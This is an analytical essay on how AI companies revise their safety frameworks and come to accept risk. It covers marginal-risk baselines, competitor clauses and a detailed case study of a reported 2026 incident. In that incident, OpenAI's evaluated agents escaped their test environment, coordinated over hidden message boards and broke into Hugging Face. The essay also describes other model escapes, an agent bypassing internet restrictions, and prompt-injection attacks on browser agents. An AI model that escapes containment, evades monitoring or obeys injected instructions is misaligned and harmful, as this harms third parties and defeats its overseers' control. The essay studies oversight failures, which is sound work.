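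How much marginal risk a model appears to add depends heavily on the age of the baseline. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* contrasts a "pre-AI" baseline, such as the technology of 2023, with a "post-AI" baseline that includes the most dangerous models already available. Its review of safety frameworks found that developers do not consistently specify which they use. With a post-AI baseline, each model can look only slightly riskier than what already exists while the total risk becomes unacceptable.

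Suppose every developer releases a model only if it is at most 10 per cent riskier than the best model already available. Each new model uses the whole allowance and becomes the baseline for the next. If the first baseline has a 1 per cent yearly chance of causing a disaster, the first release has a 1.1 per cent chance, the second 1.21 per cent, the tenth about 2.6 per cent and the twentieth about 6.7 per cent. The risk rises this way even though every assessment is honest and accurate and nobody breaks or changes the rule. If ten different companies make the first ten releases, each raises the risk only once, by 10 per cent.

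A fixed baseline would have stopped this. If the developers had allowed each model up to 50 per cent more risk than the original, the fourth release would have passed at 46 per cent and the fifth would have failed at 61 per cent.

The moving baseline allows this growth but does not cause it. If each model were only 2 per cent riskier than the last, ten releases would raise the risk by 22 per cent, and better safeguards could lower it. A fixed baseline can also become misleading over time, because a hospital or a software firm may defend itself better in 2026 than in 2023. But real assessments are much less precise than those in the example. Nobody can measure the risk of a catastrophe to within 10 per cent, so a reviewer who finds no meaningful difference between two models may be approving a much larger increase.

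### Clauses about competitors

By October 2025, thirteen organisations had published safety frameworks. Williams and colleagues found that at least six of them (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon) referred openly or implicitly to risk relative to competitors' models.

Anthropic's first policy, in September 2023, allowed looser restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless rival being about to cause a global catastrophe, and only in consultation with governments. From October 2024, Anthropic could lower its safeguards if a competitor passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's capability thresholds without equivalent protection. Anthropic reasoned that it would then add little to the risk. If it did lower its safeguards, it would acknowledge the overall danger and press the American government to regulate.

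In April 2025, OpenAI added a clause to its Preparedness Framework that lets it lower its own requirements if a rival releases a system with dangerous capabilities and no comparable safeguards. The first version, from December 2023, had no such clause. OpenAI's rationale is that the rival's release would already have limited how much OpenAI's own safeguards can achieve. Before lowering its requirements, OpenAI must rigorously confirm the facts and judge that the change would not meaningfully raise the overall risk. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's.

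Google DeepMind's first framework, from May 2024, did not mention competitors' models. In February 2025 the company wrote that its adoption of the protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. It removed that line in September 2025 but still allowed itself weaker security for a model if public models with weaker security were at least as capable, because stricter protection would then bring little benefit.

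Williams and colleagues point out how much a company would have to know before it could be sure that its safeguards make nobody safer and might reasonably stop paying for them. It would have to know what a competitor's model can do, but in May 2025 Anthropic could not say for certain whether even its own Claude Opus 4 had crossed a capability threshold. It would have to know which safeguards the competitor uses, and companies keep some of these confidential. It would also have to know that weakening its own safeguards adds nothing to the danger. For a terrorist who wants help with a biological weapon, that is true only if the terrorist knows about the competitor's model, can easily switch to it and gains nothing from using both. Where a model gives bad medical advice, the harm grows with the number of users, so a second careless company makes it worse. If one model has a 1 per cent chance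 of escaping control, a second one like it nearly doubles the total risk.

Developers can each judge correctly that they add little risk and still, together, make disaster likely. *Marginal risk is BS*, an online essay, attacks the idea of marginal risk, meaning the risk one developer adds to that created by others, as an excuse for building dangerous systems. One commenter objected that developers don't reason this way, because they believe that their own participation improves the odds of a good future. The author replied that the target was the institutional use of the idea. A commenter also disputed the assumption that, with three to ten frontier developers, each would add between a third and a tenth of the total risk. In the commenter's example, three developers each have an independent 80 per cent chance of causing a disaster, so the chance of at least one disaster is 99.2 per cent.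 If one developer stops, the chance is still 96 per cent. Each can therefore truthfully say that it adds only 3.2 percentage points, even though the danger would disappear if all three stopped.

Williams and colleagues describe two ways such clauses could lower standards. One careless company could lower its standards and the others could quickly follow, or small increases in risk that each look justified could accumulate without anyone noticing. Normalisation resembles the second, because in a rapid decline people would know that standards had changed, even if they felt unable to resist.

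Most of the proposed remedies try to keep attention on the total risk. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* recommends that developers state which baseline they use, disclose more about the factors behind the risk, and prepare to reduce the total risk by the time it becomes unacceptable. OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than its rival helps less than it might seem to, because a company that stays just above the weakest competitor can still lower its standards as that competitor does.

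Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (July 2026 version) contains a stronger procedural remedy. If an argument from marginal risk plays a major part in a decision to go ahead, Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must both approve the risk report. Anthropic also commits to acknowledging when a model poses a significant absolute risk, even if the model adds little to the total. The approval requirement puts the risk in front of people who can refuse it, which stops happening when a risk becomes normal. But Anthropic has not set a level of total risk at which the board and the trust would have to refuse.

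### What Anthropic and OpenAI changed

The largest single revision came on 24 February 2026, when Anthropic dropped its promise to hold back even if no other developer did. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) had described the original policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the company had committed to pausing if it could not put those safeguards in place in time.

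Under the new policy, Anthropic separates the measures it will take regardless of its competitors from those it recommends for the whole industry, which it does not promise to follow if others don't. It commits to delaying a highly capable model if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, or if it has strong evidence that every competitor with one has strong safety measures and it has not yet matched them. It later added that it would strongly consider a pause in other cases too.

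In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons. The first was that its thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but passing was not good evidence that the risk was high either. An extensive laboratory trial had also left the question open, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished. The second reason was that governments had acted slowly and American politics had turned against regulation. The third was that a company acting alone might be unable to achieve the safeguards for the most capable models. In the policy, Anthropic added that if one developer paused, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, though it said that this situation had not yet arisen.

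Anthropic took on new duties at the same time. It now publishes a risk report every three to six months, grades itself against published safety goals, and in some circumstances must submit a report to outside reviewers.

The uncertainty that helped to weaken the pause commitment has also led to more precaution. In May 2025 Anthropic applied its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) safeguards to Claude Opus 4 without having established that the model needed them. These safeguards include filters against help with chemical and biological weapons and tighter security against theft. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic (2026) reported in the policy's change log that it was increasingly difficult to rule out that its models had crossed a threshold for automating AI research. It judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, but still published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model.

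OpenAI has reasoned in the same way. On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out that Astra, a model still in development, had reached the "Critical" level in cybersecurity. OpenAI tightened its security and paused work on Astra that did not meet the new requirements. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company was following the approach it had adopted in 2025, when its models began to show advanced abilities in biology. More testing supported the precaution, and on 1 September OpenAI's *Path to Astra* concluded that the model did meet the threshold, because with the right tools it could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

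In these cases the companies acted because nobody could show that the model was below the threshold. That puts the burden of proof on those who think a model is safe. Barkett and colleagues say the opposite has happened across the industry.

OpenAI had also rewritten its framework in April 2025. The 2023 version provided for a dedicated effort to find new categories of risk. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* reports that the later version tracks biology and chemistry, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. OpenAI put less well-understood dangers, such as models that copy themselves or deliberately do badly on tests, in a separate research category, for which it was still developing threat models and tests. One reason OpenAI gave for the changes, in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), was to focus more sharply on the risks that matter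 most.

In August 2026 OpenAI said it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework again. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reports that OpenAI's models were approaching or crossing thresholds first set out in 2023. It also reports that OpenAI did not present its tighter safeguards solely as a response to an incident that summer, when one of its models breached the AI platform Hugging Face.

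Anthropic's changelog records several smaller revisions.

| Date | Old rule | New rule | Anthropic's stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Apply stricter safeguards to any model that can sustain and copy itself unaided | Run more tests on such a model and prepare safeguards faster | These abilities, at the levels first considered, do not call for the stricter safeguards |
| October 2024 | Test models fully every three months | Test them fully every six months | The shorter cycle favoured frequent tests over thorough ones |
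| March 2025 | Define the tests for the next safety level by the time a model reaches the current one | Reconsider all thresholds whenever safeguards go up a level | Thresholds do not fall naturally into levels |
| May 2025 | Protect ASL-3 models from theft by insiders, except highly sophisticated ones whom a state has compromised | Leave out all sophisticated insiders and all whom a state has compromised | Few employees could steal a model, and the main threats do not depend on theft |
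| July 2026 | Share complete risk reports with all staff who have regular clearance | Share them with at least 200 employees | Some of the information is highly sensitive, and the company is growing |

### Google DeepMind and the twelve frameworks

Google DeepMind has explained its revisions less fully. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) compared the February and September 2025 versions of the company's safety framework and found that several rules had become vaguer without clear justification. In February the company wrote that it "will" update its safety case, the structured argument that a model is safe enough, and in September that it "may" do so if necessary. It also replaced the names of three internal councils with "appropriate governance function".

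Google DeepMind's threshold for AI research no longer has a fixed baseline. In February the threshold was a substantial acceleration of AI progress, for example to twice the rate of 2020 to 2024. In September Google DeepMind compared progress with "historical rates" instead and gave no dates. If those rates come to include years in which AI was already speeding up the research, the threshold will rise as AI progress accelerates. Anthropic's threshold for automated research still refers to the fastest sustained progress seen before AI contributed much. In July 2026, however, Anthropic decided that a steady pace would not cross the threshold, even if progress would have been far slower without AI. It explained that the threshold is meant to catch self-reinforcing progress that keeps accelerating.

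Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI made this comparison as part of a December 2025 assessment of twelve companies' frameworks. They used 65 weighted criteria, adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover four equally weighted areas: how a company identifies risks, analyses them, treats them and governs the whole process. A company could score 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100 per cent on each criterion, where 0 meant its framework did not mention the criterion and 100 meant it met the highest possible standard. A promise that began "we may consider" scored lower than a firm one. One researcher assessed each criterion first, and two others then checked all the scores for consistency.

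Anthropic came first with 34 per cent, for the version it used before the February 2026 rewrite. OpenAI scored 33 per cent, Google DeepMind 20 per cent and Cohere, in last place, 8 per cent. The median was 18 per cent. A company that copied the best practice found among the twelve would have scored 51 per cent.

These marks cover what companies wrote, not what they did, and the standard comes from industries that have had decades to develop their practices. SaferAI had also helped to write the framework of G42, which came third. The gaps all the companies share are therefore more informative than the ranking. Every company scored below 25 per cent for defining how much risk it would accept in terms that outsiders could verify. Outsiders cannot tell when a company starts to accept more risk if it has never stated its limit.

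In February 2025 xAI, the developer of the Grok models, published a draft framework that contained specific capability thresholds. In July it released Grok 4, whose results on cybersecurity tests exceeded them. Stelling and colleagues note that the final framework, published in August, no longer included the thresholds. The draft was not a commitment, and xAI may have had good reasons to think its first figures were wrong. But because the draft was public, anyone can compare its thresholds with Grok 4's results and with the final framework.

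### Which events the revisions followed

The precautions taken over Claude Opus 4 and Astra count as learning under Barkett and colleagues' test, since both followed new information about what a model could do. But these are the easier cases, because an alarming test result gives a company an obvious reason to act. A better test is to examine what companies were responding to when they loosened a rule.

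The competitor clauses look like normalisation on Barkett and colleagues' criteria, since they are permissive and concern competition. All six companies adopted their clauses, or in Anthropic's case broadened an existing one, between October 2024 and April 2025. The Chinese company DeepSeek's widely noticed release of its R1 model in January 2025 cannot have prompted all of these changes, because Anthropic had broadened its clause three months earlier. Google DeepMind revised its framework two weeks after the release. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon were publishing their first frameworks, so they had no older rule to loosen.

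The larger problem is that some company releases an important model every few weeks, so almost any revision will closely follow a competitive event. New safety findings appear nearly as often. To learn anything from the timing, researchers would have to decide in advance which events count, then check whether companies loosen rules after competitive events more often than chance would predict. A powerful new model from a rival would also count as both a competitive event and a safety finding, because it brings commercial pressure and information about what AI can do.

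Anthropic's rewrite of February 2026 presents a different difficulty for Barkett and colleagues' test. Anthropic accepted a risk deliberately, and the test offers only learning or normalisation. It points to normalisation here because competition was among Anthropic's stated reasons, the new commitments are weaker, and some of them now depend on what competitors do. Yet Anthropic described the danger, said what it was giving up and explained why. Stelling and colleagues observe that it published far more of its reasoning than other companies have done.

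Anthropic had come to think that a pause by one company would remove a smaller share of the risk and cost more than it had previously expected, but it did not claim to have found that its models were less dangerous. These changed estimates can be good reasons to take fewer precautions. But they depend on what competitors and governments are doing, so Anthropic would have to check them again for each risk report. If it only repeated the argument in later reports, it would have started to treat the risk as normal.

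Companies also changed several rules just before the rules would have become demanding, or just after failing to meet them. This pattern fits neither half of the test. Anthropic narrowed its security standard against insiders on 14 May 2025, eight days before it first applied that standard to a model. It dropped the unilateral pause two weeks after reporting that it could hardly rule out a threshold with heavier requirements. It said openly that it wanted to restructure the policy before reaching the higher levels. In 2024 it finished a round of tests three days later than its three-month rule allowed, and then extended the interval to six months.

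An innocent explanation for this is that people examine a rule closely only when they are about to use it. Anthropic's argument about insiders is also plausible, since a way round the filters on a public model could give dangerous help to many more people than a theft would. But the sequence is uncomfortably close to the normalisation of deviance that Vaughan found at NASA. When Anthropic reviewed its first year under the policy, it found four shortfalls and judged that all posed minimal risk. The three-day delay was trivial. More seriously, some tests had left out basic techniques for getting a model to show its full ability, which could make a model look safer than it was. In that case Anthropic kept the standard and began to track such gaps systematically.

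The longer test interval is the easiest of these changes to check, because Anthropic said it would allow more thorough tests. If the tests did become more thorough, the company had learned something about how to test models, but if it ran the same tests half as often, it had reduced a precaution without gaining any safety. The changelog gives Anthropic's reason but no evidence of whether the tests became more thorough.

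## The warnings before the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident, and the response

In July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was evaluating left their test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's staff had seen signs of trouble since May, and the company later published a dated account of what they had noticed and decided. That account is the best record so far of how staff respond to warnings during a test.

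### What OpenAI's staff saw and did

OpenAI published its account of the incident on 26 August in a technical report and a shorter statement, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI's staff knew | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An agent was exchanging messages with other agents and using the internet, neither of which OpenAI allowed | OpenAI mentions no response |
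| 27 June | An alert led responders to unexpected agent activity in a cybersecurity evaluation | On-call staff advised that the run need not stop |
| 5 July | An internal service had failed, and agents had taken control of it | Took the service offline and revoked the agents' credentials |
| 7 July | They had rebuilt the service and blocked the known weakness | Resumed the evaluations |
| 11–13 July | Nothing about the intrusion into Hugging Face, which happened on these days | Nothing |
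| 17 July | Hugging Face had announced a breach the day before | Asked, as a customer, whether the breach affected OpenAI's data |
| 19 July | A new alert showed suspicious activity | Began stopping the evaluation |
| 20–21 July | OpenAI's own agents were probably responsible | Told Hugging Face, then the public |

Nearly eight weeks passed between the first observation and the decision to stop. OpenAI wrote in its technical report that, with hindsight, some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", but in its statement that they "should have". It also listed weak escalation among the causes.

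The outside investigation reveals little about these decisions. OpenAI gave the job to METR, a nonprofit that studies how people might lose control of AI, and to Redwood Research, another safety group. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI asked them to look only at events between 7 and 13 July. That excluded the May observation and the June advice.

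### Routine, uninformed or mistaken

The advice of 27 June looks most like the product of a normalised risk. Responders had found that agents were communicating with one another and moving through OpenAI's network, and they let the run continue. The evaluation measured hacking ability, so any alert about hacking could be explained as part of the test. Cheating by agents was also familiar. OpenAI describes it as a long-standing problem that affects all current frontier models, and says it has patched the vast majority of the cases it has seen. Someone who had dealt with cheating agents for years could easily have treated the new behaviour as another case of it.

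Normalisation implies that the same kind of signal once drew a stronger response, but OpenAI's account contains no earlier evaluation that staff stopped because of such a signal. The closest comparison is from elsewhere in the company, where employees were trying out a model built to work unaided for long periods. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the model got round its restrictions. OpenAI then paused access, built new tests and monitoring, and restored limited access. The company published this on 20 July, the same day it connected its other agents to Hugging Face, and said it had seen no serious circumvention by the long-running model since.

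Circumvention led to a pause at OpenAI when a model was doing employees' work, but not when models were taking a hacking test. Staff may have come to accept such behaviour only in hacking tests, where they expected it. That would be an understandable mistake, but a dangerous one because OpenAI ran those tests without the safeguards it puts on its products.

Missing information better explains the restart on 7 July. According to OpenAI, the leaders who handled the failure of 5 July did not know about the agents' message board or see why the messages mattered. One team had seen the messages in May and responders had traced them in June, so this was a case of structural secrecy. Missing information can't explain the June advice, though, because the responders had the crucial fact.

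DT Next's *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*, a reprint of a New York Times story, reports that two employees emailed top executives months before the incident to say that OpenAI was not monitoring its newest models properly during tests. According to the article, executives answered that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time. An OpenAI spokesman said that the company takes such concerns seriously. The executives may have weighed the danger and deliberately accepted it to keep to the schedule, or the risk may have become so normal that they would have given the same answer whatever the employees had written.

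OpenAI later found that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face. The test favours the monitors, because OpenAI had tuned them with the incident in mind. An alert also helps only if somebody acts on it, and the alert of 27 June had gone off as intended.

In its explanation, OpenAI calls the incident the first known case of a group of AI agents attacking without authorisation, and says that its staff did not yet understand what the agents' messages and internet access implied. On 5 July staff responded as a competent security team would to an ordinary software flaw. They shut down the service, blocked the weakness they had found and told the software's maker the next day. Yet by 8 July agents had reached the internet again. Staff had found the near miss reassuring because they had found a weakness and fixed it, but it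 was also evidence that the agents would look for another.

The incident's novelty is only a partial excuse. Agents had not cooperated on this scale before; METR and Redwood counted about 1,200 exchanging messages, some 700 of which joined the attack. But there had already been warnings about escape. Anthropic had disclosed Claude Mythos Preview's escape in April, and OpenAI's long-running model had shown how persistently a model could look for ways out.

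On these facts, missing information best explains the restart, and misjudgement best explains the belief that the rebuilt service was safe. The June advice could have come from misjudgement or from normalisation. Hindsight may also make the advice look worse than it was. If on-call staff had investigated hundreds of similar alerts and found all of them harmless, dismissing one more was not absurd. But stopping a test is cheap. Suppose a day's pause costs $100,000 and a break-in at another company costs $100 million. Pausing is then worthwhile if it has more than a 1 in 1,000 chance of preventing the break-in, and probably no one could have ruled that out on 27 June.

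### Records that could settle it

Anything the on-call staff wrote on 27 June would be the most useful document. It would point to normalisation if they described such activity as normal for this evaluation, and to a misjudgement about containment if they wrote that the agents could get no further. Investigators would also want the log of earlier alerts, to see whether staff had become less cautious. Their caution had fallen without good reason if they had stopped runs for weaker signals in the winter and had learned nothing reassuring since, but it had not fallen if they had never stopped a run.

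To test whether missing information explains what happened, investigators would need the messages the May team sent. The information got lost if the team told nobody or told only people who did not pass it on, but not if they told someone who could have stopped the runs and chose not to. The approval for the restart would also help if it named the people who gave it and recorded whether they had read the June findings and what would have made them refuse.

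OpenAI could borrow the method of the two-button experiments by showing the June alert, without identifying details, to security staff who have never worked on AI evaluations and asking whether they would stop the run. If most of them would, familiarity may have influenced the original decision, although they might also stop the run because they don't know what is harmless. If most would let it continue, the alert was probably just hard to interpret.

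Some of these records may become public. OpenAI says it is still reviewing the practices that shaped its response. *What Makes a Warning Shot?* reports that fifteen Republican state attorneys general demanded on 3 August that the company preserve all relevant data. Their letter cited reports of several internal "red flags" before the intrusion. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reports that Alabama's attorney general has also subpoenaed the company.

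### Precaution after July

OpenAI and other AI companies took more precautions after the intrusion. Two days after OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic began searching its own test records and stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that six of 141,006 runs were involved in break-ins at three organisations. The two organisations that Anthropic had managed to reach had not noticed the break-ins. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports that a wider search of 481 million transcripts found four cases, all in tests built by one outside partner. Meta disclosed a similar case in early August and attributed it to a testing company's misconfiguration, according to the Office of Rep. Lieu's *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks*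 (2026).

A company needs counts like these to estimate a risk from its precursors. Anthropic could have started counting in April, when the first break-ins happened, but began only after a competitor's disclosure. It described its cases as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because its instructions had wrongly told the models they had no internet access. That is mostly fair, but one model carried on in all four of its runs after recognising that its target was real. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) also acknowledges a case that a misconfiguration cannot explain. The UK AI Security Institute had deliberately given Claude Mythos 5 internet access for a test, and the model took unauthorised actions during it.

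By 25 July OpenAI had stopped all training and use of the model mainly responsible for the incident. It then paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which models learn by trial and error, for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release, and held back its largest planned training run for longer. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI had never before paused development over safety. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports significant costs and delays to research, and an estimated 20 per cent more computing for the activity that OpenAI now monitors.

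The most important change may be that staff who receive an alert of the most serious kind must now pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This puts the burden of proof on those who want to continue, whereas on 27 June the run continued unless someone made a case for stopping it.

The incident was only one reason for the pause. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) also cites early evidence that Astra might be dangerously good at hacking, and Fortune notes that OpenAI's safety framework already committed it to pausing at that level. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported on 7 August that the model's release could also be delayed. It is unclear how much OpenAI would have done about the intrusion alone. After a fairly short pause, OpenAI restarted the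 large run on 28 August under new requirements.

On 20 September an agent in training bypassed OpenAI's internet restrictions and sent questions to a public chatbot. The run should have stopped automatically but did not, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). The failure left people unsure whether to stop the run, and someone stopped it by hand about two and a half hours after a reviewer acknowledged an alert about it. OpenAI then paused all training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models, and said it would not resume training the model involved.

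The company responded far more strongly to this agent than to the agents of late June, although this agent had done far less. This was a clear increase in precaution, and the events of July justified it. About a week later, OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, which "didn't quite meet the bar", as CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* reports. According to DT Next, OpenAI's own researchers had raised the safety concerns, so this time a warning from staff did affect the schedule.

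Some evidence points the other way. In September, Fortune (2026) reported that independent researchers had found OpenAI's agents exchanging messages on a public German-language wiki, where the agents had been active for about two months. OpenAI's own search also found unauthorised internet access that the company had missed. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Slows Down AI Training After Cybersecurity Concerns Over New Model* (2026) mentions a Financial Times report that OpenAI had dissolved its central team for assessing catastrophic risks, which OpenAI denied. Anthropic said its guardrails already prevented the sort of behaviour that might require a pause like OpenAI's. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) observed that both companies were slowing some releases or work, but neither was stopping.

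### Ignored warnings and exaggerated ones

*What Makes a Warning Shot?* argues that the response came months late, because little about the incident was new. Besides the state hacking campaign of November 2025, the Mexican break-ins and Claude Mythos Preview's escape, it describes a May 2026 report by the security firm Dragos on a break-in at one of Mexico's largest city water utilities, in which Claude did most of the technical work. The attackers had not planned to go after the equipment that runs the water supply, but Claude identified it as a target and worked out a possible way in. Few people in government or the press reacted.

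According to the essay, the officials who accused OpenAI of missing warning signs had missed public ones themselves. The same is partly true of Anthropic, whose model had escaped months before the company searched its tests for similar cases. However, the essay describes OpenAI's incident as more serious than Anthropic's three, and therefore deserving of some of the extra attention.

Others think the alarm went too far. One objection, made in Breakthrough Journal, is that such incidents happened only in training or testing. OpenAI's figures give this some support. When OpenAI repeated the evaluation with the instructions and software that surround ChatGPT, the models' tendency to attack infrastructure fell more than a hundredfold. Platformer's *The Hugging Face attack was worse than we thought* describes investors who dismissed talk of a slowdown as an attempt by the leading companies to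 secure rules in their own favour.

At the other extreme, Ajeya Cotra, one of METR's investigators, wrote that the incident felt more than halfway to a full AI takeover. This is an expert's personal impression that nobody can measure, but the case for precaution doesn't depend on it. Agents broke into a real company, and OpenAI took a week to find out. The test setting is a poor reason to expect that it won't happen again, because developers routinely test models without their usual safeguards to learn what they can do.

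Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, told the Times that the problem was partly specific to OpenAI, which seemed to have had very bad security and sloppy training practices. If so, the incident is weaker evidence about other frontier developers, though he added that they were not much better. Ethan Perez, who leads an alignment team at Anthropic, took the more cautious view that people should act as if the incident had happened to them.

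### Worried staff

In July nearly 1,400 employees of technology companies signed a letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the American government to start planning for a coordinated slowdown. The signatories included Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and Jakub Pachocki and Mark Chen, who lead OpenAI's research. They would probably not have signed if they no longer saw any danger. But signing the letter did not commit anyone to delay a model.

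The Hugging Face intrusion contributed to Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also quit by early October and called the company's culture "broken", Digital Market Reports wrote that month. OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when it needs to. Resignations can draw attention to a danger, but they also leave fewer people inside a company who would object to later decisions.

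OpenAI dismissed three other members of its safety staff around the start of October. Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni had helped investigate the incident, and Korbak had been METR's technical contact. The third, Jasmine Wang, was a programme manager. Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, reports that OpenAI accused all three of breaking its rules on sensitive information, and did not link the dismissals to METR or the incident. The three dispute this, and wrote that colleagues were now afraid to speak up. OpenAI has not disclosed its specific reasons, so outsiders cannot judge who is right. Even if the dismissals were fair, an employee who believes Korbak was dismissed for talking to investigators will be slower to report strange observations.

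Axios reported, in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*, that many employees at both companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. Some thought the problem could be fixed, and others wanted training to stop. These employees have plainly not got used to the danger, but Boisjoly and Ebeling's fear did not stop the Challenger launch. Staff were also debating whether to keep future models for internal use only. Anthropic responded that keeping a model inside the company does not make it safe. The July incident supports this, because OpenAI had never intended to release the model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face.

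## How deployers and users come to accept known risks

An office worker who lets an AI agent read and answer her email faces some of the same dangers as a developer testing one, and usually knows less about how the model can fail. Deployers and users make such choices every day, but hardly anyone writes a dated account of them. One of these dangers is still well documented, because the companies that sell agents describe it themselves.

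### Instructions hidden in the text

A language model receives its user's request and the material it is working on as one stream of text, and it has no fully reliable way to tell which parts are instructions to follow. In a prompt injection, an attacker plants instructions in something the model will read, such as a web page or an email, and the model follows them. Fortune (2025) gives the example of invisible text on a web page that instructs an agent to share the user's emails or empty a bank account.

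OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes a prompt injection attack on Atlas, a browser with an agent that can click and type for its user. OpenAI had trained a model to attack the agent, and this model put an email in a test inbox telling the agent to send a resignation letter to the user's chief executive. When the user later asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent read the email and sent the resignation letter. OpenAI retrained the agent against attacks of this type and gave the new version to every Atlas user.

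OpenAI concedes in the same post that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'" and that the agent gives attackers more to target. It had released Atlas two months earlier. Brave, which makes a rival browser, had already warned that all AI browsers were vulnerable. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents* praises the productivity of the company's own agents but similarly acknowledges that they act with less human oversight and are targets for attackers.

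On this evidence, OpenAI had deliberately accepted the risk and was still looking for new attacks and fixing what it found. It also told users to keep the agent logged out of their accounts where possible, read its confirmation requests carefully and give it narrow instructions. But it did not say what finding would lead it to withdraw the agent, so it is hard to tell whether withdrawal was still an option.

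OpenAI also compared prompt injection to online scams, which nobody expects to eliminate. The Decoder's *OpenAI admits prompt injection may never be fully solved* objects that people can learn to spot scams, whereas only OpenAI can repair its agent, and that the comparison makes the flaw seem acceptable. This is a fair complaint about who should have to deal with the problem. The comparison is still partly reasonable, because banks have long capped losses and reversed payments to manage fraud they cannot eliminate. Such measures work less well when an agent leaks a confidential document, since nobody can reverse the leak.

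### Waiting for a major attack

In December 2025 the security researcher Johann Rehberger argued that the AI industry was normalising deviance. Models do not follow instructions consistently, especially when an attacker is involved, yet companies let their output trigger actions with real consequences. Most of the time this goes well, so companies come to "confuse the absence of a successful attack with the presence of robust security", and they become less careful or drop human oversight.

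Simon Willison, the programmer who coined the term "prompt injection", discussed the essay in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI* (Willison, 2025) because it addressed his older worry about whether anyone would care about prompt injection until it caused a loss large enough to make headlines. He has since predicted an AI "Challenger disaster". According to *Prompt Injection*, a set of online notes, by early 2026 he had made that prediction about every six months for three years, and it had not come true.

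Those quiet years are weaker evidence of safety than the shuttle's safe flights were, because the rate of attacks depends on what criminals can gain, while the failure rate of a rubber seal depends on physical conditions. Criminals had little reason to hijack agents that could only summarise web pages, so a company can learn almost nothing from the record of that period about the safety of agents that can make payments.

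Deliberate attacks are a better test, and the evidence from them has improved since Rehberger wrote. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a trial that the company commissioned from Trajectory Labs, which tried 72 prompt injections ten times each. None succeeded against three Claude models running with Anthropic's automatic checks, and an average of 0.09 per cent succeeded when the latest models ran without them. Against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, 5.83 per cent of attacks succeeded when it ran with its own automatic review and 19.03 per cent when it had full access.

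A company that trusts its agents more because of such a trial has a reason beyond good luck, but it is less clear how far the trust should go. If all 720 failed attempts were independent, the attacks' true success rate could still be as high as 0.4 per cent. But repeated tries at one scenario are not independent, and 72 independent failures would only rule out rates above about 4 per cent. Trajectory Labs had also tuned the attacks against an older Claude model, whereas a determined thief would tune them against the current one.

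The losses of 2026 support Rehberger's broad argument better than Willison's prediction. OECD's *AI-Assisted Code Review Fails to Detect Vulnerability, Enabling $100 Million Bitcoin Theft* (2026) reports that the Canadian company Coinkite had used AI to review the software in its Coldcard bitcoin wallets. The AI missed a serious flaw, and attackers stole more than $100 million. This could be a case of trusting output that was not reliable enough, but only if the AI replaced a check that people would otherwise have made. Neither this theft nor the Hugging Face intrusion was a prompt injection, and the agents in the Hugging Face intrusion misbehaved without an outsider's influence.

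Willison's own practice shows how reasonable each step towards less checking can feel. Personal Learnings, a site of reading notes, summarises a May 2026 post in which he admits that he no longer reviews every line his agents write, even for software in live use, because they have become so dependable. He compares this to relying on code from another team in the same company, but also warns that this is how deviance becomes normal. Both the comparison and the warning may be right, since good results are a reason to check less but don't show how much less.

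### The Binance theft

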